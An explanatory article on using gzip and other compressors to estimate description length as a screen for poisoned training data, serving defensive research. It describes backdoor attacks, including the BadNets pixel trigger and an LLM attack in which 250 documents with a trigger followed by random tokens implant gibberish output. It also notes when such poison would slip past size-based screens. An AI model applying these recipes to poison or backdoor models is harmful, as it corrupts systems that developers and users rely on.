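# Gzip and Other Compressors as Estimates of Description Length in Detecting Poisoned Training Data

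## What is description length, and why might it reveal poisoned data?

Data compression rewrites a file in fewer bits. A lossless compressor such as gzip, a free program found on most Unix systems, does this by exploiting patterns in the file, and a matching decompressor restores the original exactly. Files with more patterns shrink more, so compressed size is an easily computed measure of how regular a file is. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) surveys the use of compression for sorting texts into categories, recognising malware and finding anomalies.

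Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training samples so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents, and the resulting corpus is too large for people to read. A screen that needed only a compressor would be attractive because it would run on an ordinary processor and require no trained model. It is less clear whether it would catch poisoned samples. No published benchmark seems to test gzip alone as a poison detector, so the case for it rests on theory and on experiments with related methods.

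### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants. Availability attacks degrade the whole model, and targeted attacks change its predictions on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks let the model behave normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are the hardest of these to notice in use because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger.

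Gu and colleagues built the standard image example of data poisoning in *BadNets* (2017). They copied a random share of the training images in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In each copy they lit up a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner and changed the label, so that a 1 might be labelled 5. They then trained a network on the originals and the copies together. In the single-pixel attacks that turned one chosen digit into another, the network's error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17% above that of a network trained only on the originals, so a check on clean data would have passed it. It failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the lit pixel. The same method worked on a traffic-sign detector, which classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

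In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on corpora that contained a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens (words or word fragments) drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Adding 250 such documents poisoned every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few.

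The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and it varies widely between experiments. The digit attack still worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) used a rate of 3%, with trigger phrases in the text and changed labels. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made a face-recognition system respond to a chosen pattern, in one case a pair of reading glasses, with about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens.

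### Code length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it exactly under a stated coding scheme. This connects to statistics because an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to specify. An event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10.

The rule follows from the need to decode without ambiguity. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, such as a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. If L is the length of a codeword, the values of 2^−L for all the codewords in a prefix code add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Here they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A shorter codeword takes up more of this limited total, just as a likelier outcome takes up more of the total probability, so every code implies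 a probability distribution and vice versa. If the data follow a distribution, the code that matches it has the shortest average length.

A code fitted to clean data uses more bits on poisoned data than the best code for the poisoned data would. Screening for poisoned data is an attempt to detect this excess. But if the poison is simple enough, the code fitted to clean data may still use fewer bits on poisoned data than on clean data.

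The usual summary for language models is perplexity, 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to about 5.6 bits per token, and one of 200 to about 7.6. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) treats perplexity as an exponential-scale proxy for complexity per symbol, and compressed size as its linear-scale counterpart. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of text that their poisoned models wrote to see whether the attack had worked, not to search the training data.

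All these code lengths depend on a choice of code. Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is an attempt to remove that dependence by using the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for all x. This constant hardly matters for long files, but for a short training sample it can be larger than the difference one wants to detect.

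No program can compute K. The proof in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) resembles Berry's paradox, in which a short phrase seems to define a number that no short phrase can define. If some program did compute K, another program could go through the whole numbers in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 2n. This program would consist of a fixed part, c bits long, and the number n, which takes at most n bits. It would therefore describe, in at most n + c bits, a number whose shortest description has at least 2n bits, which is impossible when n is larger than c.

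K(x) can still be approximated from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, this estimate can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. Off-the-shelf compressors also approximate K(x) only from above. A small compressed size therefore proves that a file has structure, but a large one doesn't prove that structure is absent, because the compressor may have missed it.

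A string is unlikely to compress well by chance, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. At most a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

### The minimum description length principle

Kolmogorov complexity puts everything about an object into one program. The minimum description length (MDL) principle splits the description in two, and selects the hypothesis H that minimises

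L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data D with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H).

For a sequence of 10,000 bits in which 2,000 are ones, the hypothesis of a fair coin has an L(H) close to zero, and the data take 10,000 bits to encode. With a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/5, the data take about 0.722 bits per symbol, or 7,219 bits. Stating the bias means stating the count 2,000, which takes about 23 bits with a simple code for whole numbers that Grünwald describes, for a total of 7,242 bits. A hypothesis that lists the entire sequence leaves nothing else to encode but itself takes about 10,000 bits, so MDL selects the biased coin.

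In supervised learning, the receiver can already have the inputs, so only the labels need to be encoded. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) both add the bits for the model to the −log₂ probability of the labels given the inputs. To illustrate a backdoor with invented numbers, suppose a two-class model gives probability 0.99 to the correct label of every sample. A correct label then takes 0.014 bits and a wrong one 6.64 bits, so 20 poisoned samples with wrong labels take about 133 bits. If the model gains a 60-bit clause, "if the trigger is present, give the attacker's label", the same 20 labels take only 0.3 bits, and the total falls from 133 to about 60. The clause shortens the total when there are at least ten poisoned samples.

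That break-even point does not depend on the number of clean samples, provided that the trigger never occurs among them. Its resemblance to the near-constant 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues is suggestive at best, since gradient descent on a neural network is not known to perform this calculation.

### Three hypotheses about poisoned samples

The *oddity hypothesis* is that a poisoned sample takes more bits to describe than a clean one because it is unusual. NIST describes a family of defences built on the same premise, that poisoned samples typically differ from the ones the attacker does not control. The gibberish documents fit the hypothesis well. A token drawn evenly from a vocabulary of about 200,000 takes at least 17.6 bits on average under any code, so even the shortest random passage, at 400 tokens, adds about 7,000 bits that no compressor can remove. The lit pixel is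 a poor fit because fewer than 18 bits are enough to specify which of 784 pixels changed and to which of 256 grey levels, in an image that occupies 6,272 bits uncompressed. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner is always dark in clean images, so the pixel is odd compared with the rest of the dataset, but a compressor that receives one image at a time cannot make that comparison.

According to the *shared-trigger hypothesis*, poisoned samples take fewer bits to compress together than separately because they share the trigger. The conditional code length C(Bx) − C(B) measures the extra bits a sample x needs once the compressor has processed other data B. If B already contains the trigger, the compressor can replace a second copy with a short reference to the first. Activation Clustering, a defence cited by NIST, offers some indirect support. It groups training samples by a network's internal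 representations of them and isolates the backdoored ones in their own cluster. However, NIST also reports that this defence failed against backdoors in malware classifiers where the attacker left the labels unchanged. Similarity inside a trained network also may not appear as repeated bytes in a file.

MDL connects these two hypotheses, because unrelated errors must each be memorised separately, whereas errors that follow a rule can share one description of it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a version of this idea on small language models, using mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. It measured the correct answer's share of the total probability given to all candidate answers. A share of 50% means that the model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data. With random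 errors, the share was 59.0% at 86 million parameters, though smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer. With errors from a single consistent rule, it was 48.8%, so training did not filter out the false answers.

So far this agrees with the MDL account. Krestnikov then varied the length of the false rule from 1 stored constant to 64. Under that account, a longer rule should have been easier to reject, but the correct answer's share did not rise (55.6% with one constant, 51.3% with 64). He concludes that compression motivated the work but that his experiments did not establish it as the mechanism. The experiments also concern what a model comes to prefer, which is a different problem from finding bad samples in a dataset.

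The *wrong-label hypothesis* says that an incorrect label takes more bits to encode given the input than a correct one, as in the toy case, where the lengths were 6.64 and 0.014 bits. It does not cover clean-label attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the labels. The difference also disappears once the model used to compute the code lengths has learned the trigger, so a model trained on the poisoned data may encode the poisoned labels in as few bits as ordinary ones. Gzip has a further problem because, in a file that holds an image and its class number, the label is one byte among hundreds. Gzip looks for repeated strings, which gives it little basis for detecting that a 5 is the wrong label for a picture of a 1.

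Under the oddity hypothesis, poisoned samples compress to larger sizes than clean ones, and under the shared-trigger hypothesis they compress to smaller sizes. A single sample can satisfy both. Suppose a clean sample compresses to 1,000 bits, whether or not the compressor can refer to other data. An attacker replaces a passage that takes up 300 of those bits with a fixed string that takes up 360. Compressed alone, the poisoned sample takes up 1,060 bits, more than its clean neighbours. Compressed after another poisoned sample, it takes up only 720, because a 20-bit reference replaces the string. A rule that discards the samples with the largest compressed sizes would remove it in the first case and keep it in the second.

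Compressibility therefore becomes a usable detection score only once we specify what goes into the compressor, what data come before it, how the score corrects for sample length, and whether high or low values are suspicious.

### Measuring a detector

Once a score and threshold are set, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector. On a training set like the one in the glasses experiment, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 45 poisoned samples and about 6,000 clean ones.

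Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned samples but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average. If two poisoned samples score 9 and 5 and three clean ones score 7, 4 and 3, the poisoned sample scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

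An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, because the score still separates the classes, but in reverse order. If a screen treats high conditional code length as suspicious, its AUROC could be close to 1 on documents full of random tokens and close to 0 on samples that all repeat one long string. Averaging the two would give about 0.5, the same as a score with no signal.

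## How does gzip arrive at a code length, and how close is it to the shortest?

Gzip stores data in the DEFLATE format, which Phil Katz designed and Deutsch (1996) describes in full in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*. Gzip first replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, then gives the shortest codewords to the symbols that occur most often in the result. The code length of a sample is the size of the final output, including some fixed overhead.

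### DEFLATE step by step

Gzip's first stage is a version of LZ77, a method that Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published in 1977. At each position in the file, the compressor checks whether the next three bytes have already occurred in the last 32,768 bytes (the window). If they haven't, it outputs the current byte unchanged (a literal) and moves forward one byte. If they have, it looks for the longest match and outputs a reference, which consists of the match's length and the distance back to it. A match can be 3 to 258 bytes long, so a longer repeat needs several references. A match may also run past the current position. For example, if the last two bytes were XY, a reference with length 5 and distance 2 produces XYXYX.

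The format does not specify how thoroughly a program must search for matches. Deutsch recommends trying the most recent candidates first, because short distances take fewer bits, and stopping after a set number. The compressor can also look one byte ahead and, if a longer match starts there, output the current byte as a literal and use the longer match. Gzip's compression levels, from 1 to 9, control how thoroughly it searches. The same file can therefore compress to different sizes under two programs that both follow the specification, or under one program at two levels.

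The second stage is Huffman coding, which builds a prefix code from the symbol counts. DEFLATE uses one code for literals and match lengths and another for distances. Neighbouring values share a codeword, followed by extra bits that pick out the exact value. Distances from 24,577 to 32,768, for example, share one codeword and need 13 extra bits. A Huffman code is the best possible prefix code for the given counts, but each codeword has a whole number of bits, so a symbol with probability 0.99 takes at least 1 bit when the ideal is 0.014.

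The compressor divides its output into blocks and can write each one in three ways. It can use a fixed Huffman code that is part of the format, or a code fitted to the block, which it must describe at the start of the block. It can also store the bytes uncompressed, so incompressible data grows by at most 5 bytes per 32 KB block.

Gzip adds a header of at least 10 bytes, which identifies the format and may contain the original file name, and an 8-byte trailer, which holds a checksum and the original length. A screen that runs gzip on named files could therefore give one sample a larger size than another only because its file name is longer.

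### A string encoded by hand

In the 12-byte string abcabcabcabc, the first three letters are new, so gzip stores them as literals. The other nine repeat what came three bytes earlier, so gzip encodes them as a single reference with length 9 and distance 3. With the fixed Huffman code, the output is as follows.

| Element | Codeword | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Block header (last block, fixed code) | 1 01 | 3 |
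| Literal a | 10010001 | 8 |
| Literal b | 10010010 | 8 |
| Literal c | 10010011 | 8 |
| Length 9 | 0000111 | 7 |
| Distance 3 | 00010 | 5 |
| End of block | 0000000 | 7 |
| Total | | 46 |

The string has shrunk from 96 bits to 46, which fill 6 bytes. The header and trailer bring the file to 24 bytes, twice the size of the original. An actual gzip program may split the string a little differently and use a few more bits. A string of twelve different letters would take 106 bits, or 32 bytes in the finished file. Gzip produces a smaller file for the repetitive string, but both files are larger than the original strings.

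Longer repeats add very few bits to the output. If abc occurs 87 times in a row, the 261-byte string compresses to 47 bits, one more than before.

Under the fixed code, a reference takes between 12 and 31 bits, depending on its length and distance. A three-letter repeat from the far end of the window takes 25 bits as a reference, one more than as three literals. A 20-letter trigger phrase takes 160 bits as literals and at most 27 as a reference, so the reference saves at least 133 bits. But gzip can use a reference only if an earlier copy lies within the previous 32 KB. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered over a web corpus would rarely be that close together, so a single pass of gzip over the corpus would almost never encode one document's trigger as a reference to another's.

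### Other compressors

Bzip2 works on blocks of up to 900,000 bytes and applies the Burrows-Wheeler transform, a reversible reordering that sorts characters by the text that follows them. This tends to put equal characters side by side, which makes them easy to encode.

LZMA, used by the xz program and the 7z format, keeps LZ77's references but allows windows of a gigabyte or more. Its second stage adapts to the data as it encodes and can use a fraction of a bit for a symbol. Zstandard is also based on LZ77, with larger windows than gzip and a second stage designed for speed.

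PPM (prediction by partial matching) counts which bytes followed earlier occurrences of the last few bytes and turns the counts into probabilities for the next byte. It doesn't use references to earlier text. An arithmetic coder then encodes the whole sequence as a single number, which avoids rounding each symbol's code length up to a whole number of bits.

### Why use an off-the-shelf compressor?

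Gzip needs no training and starts each run with an empty window, so it cannot have learned an attacker's trigger beforehand, whereas a model trained on the poisoned corpus may have. This holds only when gzip compresses a sample alone, because the window may contain the trigger if other training data come first. Zstandard can load a dictionary built from example files, and that dictionary may contain poison if the files come from the corpus.

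Gzip also needs little time and memory. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. On that text, gzip took 101 nanoseconds per byte and used 1.6 MB of memory. At that rate, one processor would compress a terabyte of text in about 28 hours. The results are repeatable, since the same version of gzip at the same level always produces the same size from the same bytes and header settings.

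The remaining reason is that the compressed size is a valid upper bound. Gzip's output together with a decompressor amounts to a program that prints the original file x. If C(x) is the compressed size in bits, then

K(x) ≤ C(x) + c,

where c is the length of the decompressor plus a few instructions to run it on the data. No assumption about the origin of x is necessary. A language model's probabilities give a bound in the same way, but there c includes the model, unless the sender and receiver both have it already.

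### How much the bound says about one sample

The constant c matters most for short files. Mahoney adds the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor to each result. For gzip, this archive is 38,801 bytes, which is 0.004% of a billion-byte file but almost 39 times the size of a 1,000-byte training sample. For such a sample, a program that contains the bytes and prints them gives a better bound on K(x) than gzip does.

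Many programming languages already include a gzip decompressor, which reduces c to a line of code. By the invariance theorem, however, the choice of language changes K(x) by at most a constant. This constant comes from the length of an interpreter, since an interpreter for language V, written in language U, turns every V program into a U program.

The theorem puts no general limit on the length of that interpreter. One can even design a language in which a one-bit program prints a particular training sample. A statement such as "this sample has a complexity of 3,000 bits" therefore means little without a fixed language. Differences between compressed sizes are safer, because c is the same for all samples and cancels in C(x) − C(y).

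A similarly good lower bound on K(x) would show how far C(x) is from K(x), but no program can compute one. The Berry-style argument that K is uncomputable also shows that any computable lower bound that holds for every string must stay below some fixed number, even for files of many gigabytes.

Counting arguments show that most strings are nearly incompressible, but they cannot prove that a particular file is. A pseudorandom number generator can turn a short seed into a megabyte that gzip cannot shrink, even though the generator and seed together form a short program for it. The *Generic Compression Benchmark* tests compressors on a million strings printed by random Turing machines (simple abstract computers) run with a time limit, so each string has a known generating process. Its results are still ratios to the output size of another compressor, not to the length of the shortest program.

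Gzip's code length can also be far above K for very regular data. Since a reference covers at most 258 bytes and takes at least 2 bits, no file can shrink by a factor of more than 1,032. A billion zero bytes would still take up about 969,000 bytes, but a one-line program can print them.

### What Lempel-Ziv optimality promises

Theorems about the Lempel-Ziv methods seem to offer more than an upper bound. In 1978 Ziv and Lempel published a second method, LZ78, that builds an explicit dictionary of phrases instead of searching a window. They proved that it reaches the best compression ratio possible for any finite-state compressor, meaning one with a fixed amount of memory, as Lagarde and Perifel (2017) recall in *Lempel-Ziv*. The result holds in the limit of ever longer sequences, which need not be random.

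A random source is stationary if its statistics do not change over time, and ergodic if one sufficiently long sample shows its typical behaviour. On data from a source that is both, the number of bits per symbol under LZ78 provably converges to the entropy rate, the lowest average that any code can achieve. The same is true of LZ77 if its window grows without limit.

Gzip's window does not grow. If a file consists of 40,000 random bytes followed by an exact copy of them, every match lies 40,000 bytes back, outside the window. Gzip's output would be about as long as the whole file, whereas LZMA would reduce it to about half. The statistics of a training corpus also change constantly, for example when English text is followed by computer code or tables. Poisoning also breaks the assumption of constant statistics, because the attacker's documents come from a different source than their neighbours.

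Training samples are also much too short for a theorem about limits to be useful. In a 200-byte sample, almost every string occurs for the first time, so gzip has little to refer back to. The header and trailer add 18 bytes, or 9% of the original size. A Huffman code fitted to the sample might save some bits on the letters, but its description often takes tens of bytes, so the fixed code may be the better choice for short inputs. Gzip then rounds the result up to whole bytes. The lit pixel in the digit images from *BadNets* takes fewer than 18 bits to specify, so it would add only about two bytes to the compressed length even if gzip encoded it perfectly.

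The 18 bytes of header and trailer would not matter if every score were a difference between sizes, but in ratios they make short samples look less regular than they are. If one sample compresses from 100 bytes to 80 and another from 1,000 to 500, those 18 bytes add 18 percentage points to the first ratio and 1.8 to the second.

### One gigabyte of Wikipedia

Comparing gzip with a better compressor gives a minimum for how much longer its output is than the shortest possible. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, as of September 2026 gzip reduced Mahoney's billion bytes of text to about 323 MB, and the leading entry, fx2-cmix-transformer, reduced them to about 97 MB. Both figures include the decompressor. That is 2.58 bits per byte of text for gzip and 0.78 for the leading entry, so at least 70% of gzip's output was redundant.

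Mahoney's March 2026 table shows how the other programs compare. The times come from different computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Program | Method | Size with decompressor (MB) | Bits per byte | Compression time (ns per byte) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | LZ77, 32 KB window | 322.6 | 2.58 | 101 | 1.6 |
| bzip2 | Burrows-Wheeler | 254.0 | 2.03 | 379 | 8 |
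| zstandard | LZ77, larger window | 215.7 | 1.73 | 701 | 792 |
| xz | LZMA, 1 GB window | 197.4 | 1.58 | 5,876 | 6,000 |
| ppmd | PPM | 184.0 | 1.47 | 880 | 256 |
| nncp | neural network | 107.3 | 0.86 | 241,871 | 7,600 |

Compared with gzip, ppmd produces output 43% smaller but takes about nine times the computing time. The neural compressor nncp, which led the table in March, needed almost three days for the same file. By September the record had fallen by about another 10 MB. That record is only an upper bound on the shortest length, and nobody knows how much further it can fall.

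These figures do not carry over directly to single training samples. A program compressing a gigabyte can use patterns from the first half to encode the second, and xz can refer to an article hundreds of megabytes back. A 1,000-byte document compressed on its own offers neither advantage. The ranking of the programs also depends on the file. Wizwand's *Lossless Compression on alice29.txt (test)*, a page that collects published results, gives figures for a text of about 152,000 bytes. On that text, bzip2 needed 2.27 bits per byte, xz 2.55, zstandard 2.59 and gzip 2.85. Gzip was also last on the gigabyte, but there xz and zstandard clearly beat bzip2.

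### Small edits and the one-bit catastrophe

Poisoning often changes only a small part of a sample, so it matters how much a small edit changes the compressed size. Such an edit changes the complexity K(x) only slightly, because the edited string can be described by the shortest program for the original plus an instruction such as "replace character 512 with q". In *Sensitivity of string compressors and repetitiveness measures*, Akagi, Funakoshi and Inenaga (2021) point out that this instruction takes on the order of log n bits for a string of length n, and they conclude that a good approximation of K should change equally little.

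LZ78 can fail this test badly. It cuts the file into phrases, each made of an earlier phrase plus one new bit. Lagarde and Perifel give the example 00010110100001, which becomes 0, 00, 1, 01, 10, 100, 001. The ideal file for LZ78 lists the first bit of some string, then its first two bits, then its first three, and so on, because each item is then exactly one phrase. Adding one bit at the front shifts all the phrase boundaries. Phrases then begin at many different points in the underlying string, and LZ78 has to build up its dictionary separately for each starting point.

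Lagarde and Perifel's bounds imply that a certain billion-bit file compresses to at most 960,000 bits, but to at least 3.8 million if a 0 is added to the front. In a simulation with about 8 million bits, adding the bit raised the number of phrases from about 4,100 to more than 200,000. Lagarde and Perifel also constructed an infinite sequence whose compression ratio is zero without the extra bit and positive with it, which answered an open question known as the "one-bit catastrophe".

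*Lempel-Ziv: a "One-bit Catastrophe" but not a Tragedy* reports that a file LZ78 compresses well enough remains compressible when a bit is added in front. If the original file has n bits and d phrases, the new file has at most 3√(nd) phrases.

Gzip does not suffer the catastrophe in this form. LZ77 can copy a string starting anywhere in its window, so it recovers soon after an edit. Akagi and colleagues proved that a single edit can at most double the number of phrases in LZ77. In LZSS, a variant that outputs either a literal or a reference, as DEFLATE does, the number can at most triple. These limits are tight, but they apply to idealised compressors and count phrases rather than bits.

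Blocki, Lee and Yepes Garcia (2025), in *Differentially Private Compression and the Sensitivity of LZ77*, analyze a compressor closer to gzip, because they measure the output length and include a window of size W. They show that changing one character in an input of length n changes the output length by at most a constant times W^(2/3) log n. For gzip's window, W^(2/3) is 1,024. A 1,000-byte sample is smaller than the window, so its length replaces W, and the expression is about 1,000 before the unknown constant. The corresponding expression for K is log n, which is about 10. The proof does not cover Huffman coding, and the bound is for the worst case, which ordinary text may never approach.

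The string from the hand-worked example shows a milder version of the effect. Changing its sixth letter from c to x gives abcabxabcabc, which the compressor encodes as six literals, a reference with length 5 and distance 6, and another literal. The output grows by 33 bits, from 46 to 79, although about 12 bits are enough to name one of 12 positions and a new byte. The increase is this large because the x interrupts a repeat. In a passage without repeats, replacing one letter with another might not change the size at all.

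Bzip2 is more sensitive to small changes in its input than LZ77, but much less sensitive than LZ78. Akagi and colleagues report that adding one character can multiply the number of runs after a Burrows-Wheeler transform, which bzip2 uses, by a factor that grows with log n.

### Can a loose bound still rank samples correctly?

A detector needs only to place poisoned samples above or below clean ones, so a loose bound may be good enough. Write s(x) for the slack C(x) − K(x), the number of bits by which gzip overshoots. For two samples x and y,

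C(x) − C(y) = [K(x) − K(y)] + [s(x) − s(y)].

If gzip overshoots the shortest code length by the same amount on every sample, it still ranks the samples in the same order as their shortest code lengths, however large the overshoot. Only variation in the overshoot causes ranking errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poisoned samples take exactly 160 bits more than clean ones under the best possible code, and that gzip's overshoot follows a normal distribution across samples. With a standard deviation of 100 bits, gzip would rank a random poisoned sample above a random clean one 87% of the time. With a standard deviation of 400 bits, it would do so 61% of the time.

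Samples of the same length, language and format probably have similar slack, but no theorem guarantees it, and nobody can measure s(x) because K(x) is unknown. Running several compressors on the same samples provides a partial check. If each compressor's slack were constant across samples, they would all produce the same ranking as K, so if two rankings disagree, at least one differs from the ranking by K. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rankings are correct, especially between gzip and zstandard, because both are based on LZ77 and may miss the same structure.

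A tighter bound is not necessarily a better guide. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that large language models compress text well but give unpredictable results when used to judge how similar two texts are from their joint compressed size. They write that this is likely because two texts joined together are unlike anything in the model's training data. Gzip's cruder method does not use a learned model of how a document should continue.

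A compressed size does not have to match K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text, to be useful for detection. A short program can produce gibberish from a pseudorandom generator, so an ideal compressor would make it very small. Gzip cannot find that program, so its output stays large. This error helps if the aim is to find documents that look random.

Attacks on encrypted web traffic show that small differences in compressed size can carry precise information. Blocki and colleagues describe attacks, including CRIME, that exploit the length of compressed messages, which encryption does not hide. In their example, a message contains the words "secret password is:" followed by a guess. If the guess is "password", the compressor can replace it with a reference to the earlier word. Under DEFLATE's fixed code, the guess and the space before it would then take 14 bits instead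 of 72, and an eavesdropper could see the difference without decrypting anything.

This works because the messages are identical except for the guess, so nearly all of the slack cancels. Two documents in a training corpus usually also differ in length, subject and style, and each difference can change the compressed size by far more than 58 bits.

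## Which scores built from compressed sizes could flag poisoned data?

A useful score has to reduce the effect of length, subject and style on compressed size. It can do so by comparing a sample's compressed size with its original length, with trusted data, with another sample or with the data of each class.

### Four scores and their costs

The *compression ratio* of a sample x is its compressed size C(x) divided by its length. A ratio far above the corpus norm suggests random-looking content, as in the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, and a ratio far below it suggests heavy repetition. The score requires compressing each sample once and uses no other data, so it does not measure how common a string is in the rest of the corpus. Gzip's fixed overhead inflates the ratios of short samples, so it is safest to compare samples of similar length.

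The *conditional code length* C(Bx) − C(B) compares x with reference data B that the developer trusts. A high value means that x shares few strings with B. The sample may be poisoned, or it may just cover a subject or use a language that B lacks. Longer samples get higher values, so Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, divide a similar score by the number of symbols. They call this step crucial when all documents share a single threshold.

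A simple program would compress B again for every sample. Gzip can use only the last 32 KB of B, but compressing that much along with a 1,000-byte sample takes about 34 times as long as compressing the sample alone. At the speed Mahoney measured for gzip, one processor would then need about 40 days instead of 28 hours to compress a terabyte of such samples. A zstandard dictionary built from B avoids most of this extra time, because the program then compresses only the sample.

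The *normalized compression distance* (NCD) compares two samples:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If y has the larger compressed size, the numerator is the number of extra bytes needed to compress y after x, and the denominator is the compressed size of y alone. The result is close to 0 for near-copies and close to 1 for unrelated samples. In an illustration by Hurwitz and colleagues, two strings with a common pattern compress to 4 bytes each and 5 bytes together, so their NCD is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. A third string compresses to 5 bytes alone and 8 bytes together with the first, which gives (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

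A screen could use NCD to look for samples far from all others, as the oddity hypothesis predicts, or for groups that are unusually close, as the shared-trigger hypothesis predicts. But a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and with 1,000 bytes per document, gzip would need roughly three years on one processor to compare them all. Hurwitz and colleagues describe two faster approaches from malware research. One computes NCD only between each file and a fixed set of reference files. The other, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance, extracts the set of phrases that a Lempel-Ziv compressor would build for each file and compares these sets. It processes each file only once, although the sets must still be compared with each other.

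The *class code length* can expose a wrong label. For each class i, the developer joins the training samples of that class into one reference B_i and computes

Δ_i(x) = C(B_i x) − C(B_i).

A classifier that follows the MDL principle assigns x to the class with the smallest Δ_i. To check an existing label y, one can subtract the smallest Δ among the other classes from Δ_y. A positive result means x takes fewer bits to describe given another class's data than given the data labeled y.

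The reference for class y must not contain x, or gzip could replace x with pointers to its own copy and every label would look correct. Similarly, if an attacker has moved many samples with the same trigger into class y, the copies of the trigger in the reference lower Δ_y and make the false label look more plausible. References built only from trusted samples avoid this.

| Score | Formula | Suspicious values | Compressions for n samples |
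|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | C(x) / length of x | very high or very low | n |
| Conditional code length | C(Bx) − C(B) | high | n + 1 |
| NCD | [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)} | high to all samples, or low within a group | about n²/2 |
| Class code length | Δ_y − smallest Δ of another class | positive | about n × number of classes |

### When NCD and the MDL rule agree

Hurwitz and colleagues prove that, for a sample x, NCD and conditional code length are lowest for the same context if all the candidate contexts s_i have the same compressed size L. Each context may be a single sample or a whole class. The conditional code length is C(s_i x) − C(s_i), where C(s_i) is always L. NCD also uses the minimum and maximum of L and C(x), which are the same for every context. Only C(s_i x) varies, so both scores are lowest for the context with the smallest C(s_i x).

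The two rules can disagree when the contexts differ in size. In an invented example, x compresses to 100 bytes. A small context compresses to 100 bytes alone and 160 with x, so x adds 60 bytes and the NCD is 0.60. A large context compresses to 400 bytes alone and 450 with x, so x adds 50 bytes, but the NCD is (450 − 100)/400 = 0.875. The MDL rule therefore selects the large context, while NCD selects the small one.

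The theorem compares contexts for a single sample, which is what a classifier needs. A screen often has to rank many samples against a single reference B, and there the two scores measure different things even though the context never changes. If B is larger than x when compressed, the definition of NCD becomes

NCD(B, x) = 1 − [C(x) − Δ(x)] / C(B), where Δ(x) = C(Bx) − C(B).

Conditional code length ranks samples by how many more bytes they take after B, whereas NCD ranks them by how many bytes B saves. If B compresses to 10,000 bytes, a document that takes 400 bytes alone and 380 after B has an NCD of 0.998, and one that takes 600 alone and 500 after B has an NCD of 0.990. Conditional code length rates the second document as more unusual because it adds 500 bytes rather than 380, but NCD rates the first as more unusual because B saves only 20 bytes on it rather than 100.

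### A shared trigger in 1,000-byte documents

This hypothetical calculation assumes a corpus of 1,000-byte documents, some of which contain the same 20-byte trigger. *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured rate of 3.38 bits per character for gzip on AG News, a collection of short news articles. At that rate, a document takes 3,380 bits, and 20 bytes of ordinary text take about 68 bits.

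If the attacker replaces 20 ordinary bytes with an unusual string that takes 160 bits as literals, the compressed document grows by 92 bits, or 2.7%. A trigger made of common words might not change the compressed size at all. If the compressed sizes of clean documents follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, even a document poisoned with the unusual string would be larger than a random clean one only 58% of the time.

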